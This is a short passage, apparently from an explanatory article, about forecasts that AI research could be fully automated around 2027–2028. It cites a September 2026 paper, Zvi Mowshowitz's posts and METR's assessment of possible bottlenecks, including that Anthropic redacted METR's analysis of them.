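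Several people have extended these trends to full automation. In September 2026, 22 researchers published a paper that tentatively extrapolated that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. After METR's report, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put fully automated AI research less than a year away. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, he gave somewhat less than even odds that it would happen in 2027, and noted that a deliberate slowdown would delay it.

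These extrapolations assume that nothing essential runs short. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data or computing would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and it wasn't confident that it had found them all. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks.
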